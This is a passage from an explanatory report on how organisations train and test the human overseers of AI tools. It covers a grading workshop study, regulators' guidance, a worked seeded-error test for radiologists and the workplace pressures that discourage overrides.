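Operators can learn when to intervene and whom to tell through practice. In one of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' examples, software alerts a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. A radiologist could practise overriding the tool and then phoning whoever is on call to report a run of missed bleeds. The EDPS checklist also calls for a documented way to settle disagreements between two overseers, or between an overseer and a system's high-confidence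 output.

Managers and buyers need less technical detail, but their decisions limit what everyone else can do. The EDPS recommends refresher training on oversight for top management. Abbasi and colleagues want buyers to specify how users can override a system, who must approve changes to the model and how the supplier will tell users about those changes. They also want representative users to try the system in realistic scenarios before the organisation accepts it. These proposals are conceptual, and Abbasi and colleagues leave testing them to future work.

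### Why the role itself must be taught

People who are good at a task may still not know how to oversee a system that does it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work in psychology or computer science. An OpenAI model had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and participants had 20 minutes to check its grading. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer.

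Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. With 82 answers, they had less than 15 seconds for each, and all four groups later agreed that this was unworkable. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits" because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. Another blamed the lack of information about the system. Some felt useless, bored or frustrated.

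On reflection, participants suggested several other approaches. They could look for points the AI had wrongly awarded or students it had wrongly failed, or check answers with no marks or full marks. Some preferred to check whatever was easiest or most fun. One participant, who tried to protect students from failing unfairly, had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another felt bad about lowering people's marks.

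These approaches catch different errors and benefit different students, so the university should choose one and train overseers to use it. An overseer who needs a minute per answer can check only 20 of the 82. If the priority is to prevent wrongful failures, those 20 should be answers from students just below the pass mark. The other 62 would go unchecked unless the university allowed more time.

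Participants expected the AI to do worst on extreme cases, but they had no evidence for this. People taught to check selectively could therefore choose the wrong cases to check, unless the course also covers the system's actual failures.

In the workshops, capable people misunderstood the overseer's role. Whether training would correct this is unclear, because the researchers didn't compare trained and untrained overseers or count the grading errors that participants caught. Better design might also help. When the groups sketched their own interfaces, two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer so that overseers wouldn't feel obliged to review every one.

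### How much of the official guidance has been evaluated?

The European Commission collects examples of AI training from companies and public bodies. Its *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* describes more than 40, including formal courses, workshops and schemes in which colleagues teach each other. In *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025), which launched the collection, the Commission states that publishing a practice does not mean it has endorsed or evaluated it. An organisation that copies a practice is not presumed to comply with Article 4 of the AI Act, and legislators have since softened the duty in that article. Some of the organisations may have evaluated their own courses, but a course's inclusion in the collection is not evidence that it works.

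The Dutch authority offers a method instead of examples. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Building AI literacy* (2025) recommends four steps:

1. List the organisation's AI systems, their risks, the people who work with them and what those people already know.
2. Set measurable goals for each role, starting with the riskiest systems.
3. Carry out the training, with support and a budget from the board.
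4. Check whether people have met the goals, and adjust the training.

Few organisations seem to monitor AI literacy fully. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked Dutch organisations about their practices in April 2025. Of those that replied, 22% monitored AI literacy, 45% did so partly and 33% did not, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority publishes AI literacy implementation guide*. The share of all Dutch organisations that monitor it may be lower, because the authority assumes that many respondents were ahead of the rest. It also reports that organisations were still experimenting with ways to measure what people know and what effect training has.

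The recommendation to show operators real failures has some experimental support, including the spacecraft experiments in the previous section. Most of the other guidance is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it on overseers. An organisation that follows the guidance still needs to check whether its own staff have become better at catching errors.

### A seeded-error test, step by step

A seeded-error test places known errors among realistic outputs and counts how many an overseer catches. Two data protection regulators, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the UK's ICO (in *Human review*), already suggest a similar test, which they call "mystery shopping", after the practice of sending pretend customers into shops. The EDPS checklist calls for organisations to record how accurately and how fast operators respond, but doesn't specify a pass mark or how many errors to plant.

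A hospital could run the test as follows:

1. **Choose realistic errors.** Collect scans on which the tool really missed a bleed and a follow-up scan later confirmed it. Include errors that radiologists caught at the time as well as those they missed, since the second group is probably harder. Also include some kinds of error that the course did not cover.
2. **Mix them with correct outputs.** In a made-up test, each radiologist reads 200 scans that the tool labelled "no bleed". The label is wrong on 20 of them and right on 180.
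3. **Count catches and false alarms.** A radiologist who flagged all 200 scans would catch every bleed, so the first number means little without the second.
4. **Compare with an untrained group.** Decide at random who takes the course first, then give both groups the same scans.
5. **Repeat the test after some months.** Use new scans, because people may remember the old ones. The EDPS warns that an update can make earlier training obsolete, which is another reason to repeat it.

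Suppose one radiologist catches 14 of the 20 bleeds, or 70%. With only 20 chances, luck can change that rate a lot. A simple way to estimate the uncertainty is to add two catches and two misses, which gives 16 out of 24, or 66.7%. The standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333 ÷ 24), or about 0.096. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.189, so the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 86%. The hospital cannot tell whether this radiologist would normally catch half of such errors or five in six.

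If four radiologists each read a different set of 200 scans and catch 56 of 80 bleeds between them, the rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 59% to 79%. Four times as many errors make it roughly half as wide. The four sets should contain different errors, because if all four radiologists read the same 20, they might all miss the same few difficult ones, and the calculated interval would be too narrow.

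Now suppose that four untrained radiologists read the same four sets:

| | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds caught, out of 80 | 56 (70%) | 44 (55%) |
| Healthy scans flagged, out of 720 | 36 (5%) | 18 (2.5%) |
| Errors left after review | 24 + 36 = 60 | 36 + 18 = 54 |

The trained group caught 15 percentage points more bleeds. If we treat each reading as independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 30 points, so the course probably helped, though perhaps only slightly. If each group had only one radiologist, and the trained one caught 14 of 20 bleeds and the other 11, the interval would run from about −15 to 45 points, which is too wide to show whether the course helped. Even with four radiologists in each group, one unusually good reader could account for much of the difference. Testing everyone before the course as well would help rule that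 out.

The trained group also made more errors overall, because it flagged twice as many healthy scans. In the test, the course led radiologists to catch 12 more bleeds and raise 18 more false alarms, or 1.5 false alarms for each extra bleed caught. The ratio would be much higher in ordinary work, where bleeds are rarer. If the tool wrongly labels 100 of 10,000 scans "no bleed" and radiologists behave as they did in the test, the course would lead them to catch 15 more bleeds and raise about 248 more false alarms, or more than 16 for each extra bleed caught. That may well be worthwhile for a condition that can kill, but a lender whose course had the same effect on its loan officers might decide otherwise.

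If the trained group catches 48 of 80 bleeds when retested six months later, its rate has fallen from 70% to 60%, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. A second low result would be a better reason to change the training course.

The law may also rule out the comparison with an untrained group. Once Article 26(2) of the AI Act applies, a hospital will not be allowed to let people without the necessary training oversee a high-risk system. It could still test new staff on stored scans before they start using the tool, or compare a new course with the existing one.

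A hospital with only three or four radiologists could test each of them before and after the course, using a different set of scans each time. Half would get the sets in the reverse order, so that a difference in difficulty didn't look like an effect of the training. Part of any improvement might still come from having taken the test before.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

The hospital should treat 70% as an optimistic estimate of how many similar errors its radiologists would catch at work. In the made-up test, one output in ten is wrong, and the radiologists know somebody is watching. At work, they might meet one wrong output in a hundred, on a busy night, when automation complacency may have set in.

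Planted errors also cover only faults the hospital already knows about. A new scanner might cause a fault nobody has seen before, and a good score on known faults does not show that radiologists would notice it. Errors that staff invent are probably even less representative, since they may look odd in ways that real ones don't.

Planting a few errors in everyday work solves part of this problem. The EDPS gives the example of Threat Image Projection, software used in airports. It occasionally adds a fictional weapon or other threat to an X-ray image of a bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. This keeps screeners alert and gives them both practice and a score.

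Getting a useful number this way takes time. If a radiologist reviews 50 scans a day and one in 100 is a planted case, they will see one every two working days and need 40 working days to see 20. Four radiologists would see 80 in total over the same period. Planted cases also take time away from patients, and adding more would make errors seem more common than they are.

A planted error must never affect a real decision. The EDPS recommends planting errors only when the test can't harm individuals or operators' performance. The safest method is a separate session with stored or artificial cases. If the hospital plants errors during normal work, several precautions would make sense:

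- Use copies of old scans under invented patient names, and leave the tool's output for current patients alone.
- Have the software reveal the planted case as soon as the radiologist decides, before anyone can order treatment.
- Pause the test when urgent scans are waiting.
- Keep planted cases out of medical records, error statistics and any data used to retrain the model.

Radiologists should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when. They also need to know what happens to their scores. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that organisations should check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes they make when going against the algorithm.

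### What training cannot repair

People can score low for reasons other than poor training. They may lack the time to check, the authority to act or the energy to concentrate, or the error may be impossible to see. The hospital can often identify the cause by repeating the test under different conditions.

If radiologists catch 90% of planted errors when they can take as long as they like but 60% at their normal pace, they already know enough but have too little time, and the hospital needs to change the workload. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests going through the process with reviewers to see how long a decision takes. The hospital could then set a maximum number of scans per shift, as the EDPS recommends. If a careful check takes four minutes, a radiologist can do 90 in six hours, so with a target of 150, some scans will get less time. The hospital would have to hire more people,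 use the tool on fewer patients or openly accept that nobody will properly check some of its outputs.

Training advisers in Polish job centres to recognise an algorithm's mistakes would have made little difference, because they had little freedom to correct them. From 2014 to 2019, the job centres used the algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but according to a handbook, the system recorded every change. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that advisers rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides.

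Herrmann (2026) points out in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that managers' rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice. A written right to override may therefore not be enough. To check whether radiologists use it, a hospital could ask them to record privately which outputs they think are wrong, then compare these records with their overrides. If they recognise errors but let them stand, managers should remove whatever is deterring them, such as a form they must fill in only when they override. The EDPS also wants operators to be able to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a wider fault.

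Targets can have a similar effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because managers rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. An organisation that wants fairer decisions would have to change what it asks of staff and what it rewards, as well as its training.

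To check whether fatigue affects oversight, a hospital can compare the share of planted errors people catch in the first and last hours of a shift. If the share falls, shorter sessions are more likely to help than more training on vigilance. The EDPS recommends rotating people between tasks, giving them no other work while they oversee a system and requiring breaks after demanding decisions. Occasional planted errors may also help people stay alert, but people still need rest.

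Training cannot teach overseers to catch errors that no human can detect. For example, a follow-up scan might reveal a bleed that the tool missed, but senior radiologists might still be unable to see it on the first scan, even with unlimited time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a general version of this problem, calling it "an impossible task" for people to check in real time the work of a machine that outperforms them.

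The hospital could give radiologists more information, for instance by scanning high-risk patients again after a few hours. It could also have a supervisor compare the tool's results with what later happened to patients, though this would reveal the problem too late to help some of them. If neither is good enough, the hospital should restrict the tool to patients for whom it is reliable, or stop using it. It should not count a radiologist's signature as protection against an error that the radiologist cannot see.

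Herrmann describes a choice between using only systems that have proved highly reliable and using less reliable ones under strict human oversight. The second option makes sense only if overseers can catch enough of the errors, which organisations can check with a seeded-error test before the system goes into use. The EDPS also advises organisations not to put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm.

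Stopping a system is also practical only if somebody can do the work without it. The ICO suggests a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long it will last while developers fix the fault. The hospital would need enough radiologists on call to read every scan unaided. They also need to stay in practice, so the EDPS recommends periodically testing how well operators decide without the system.
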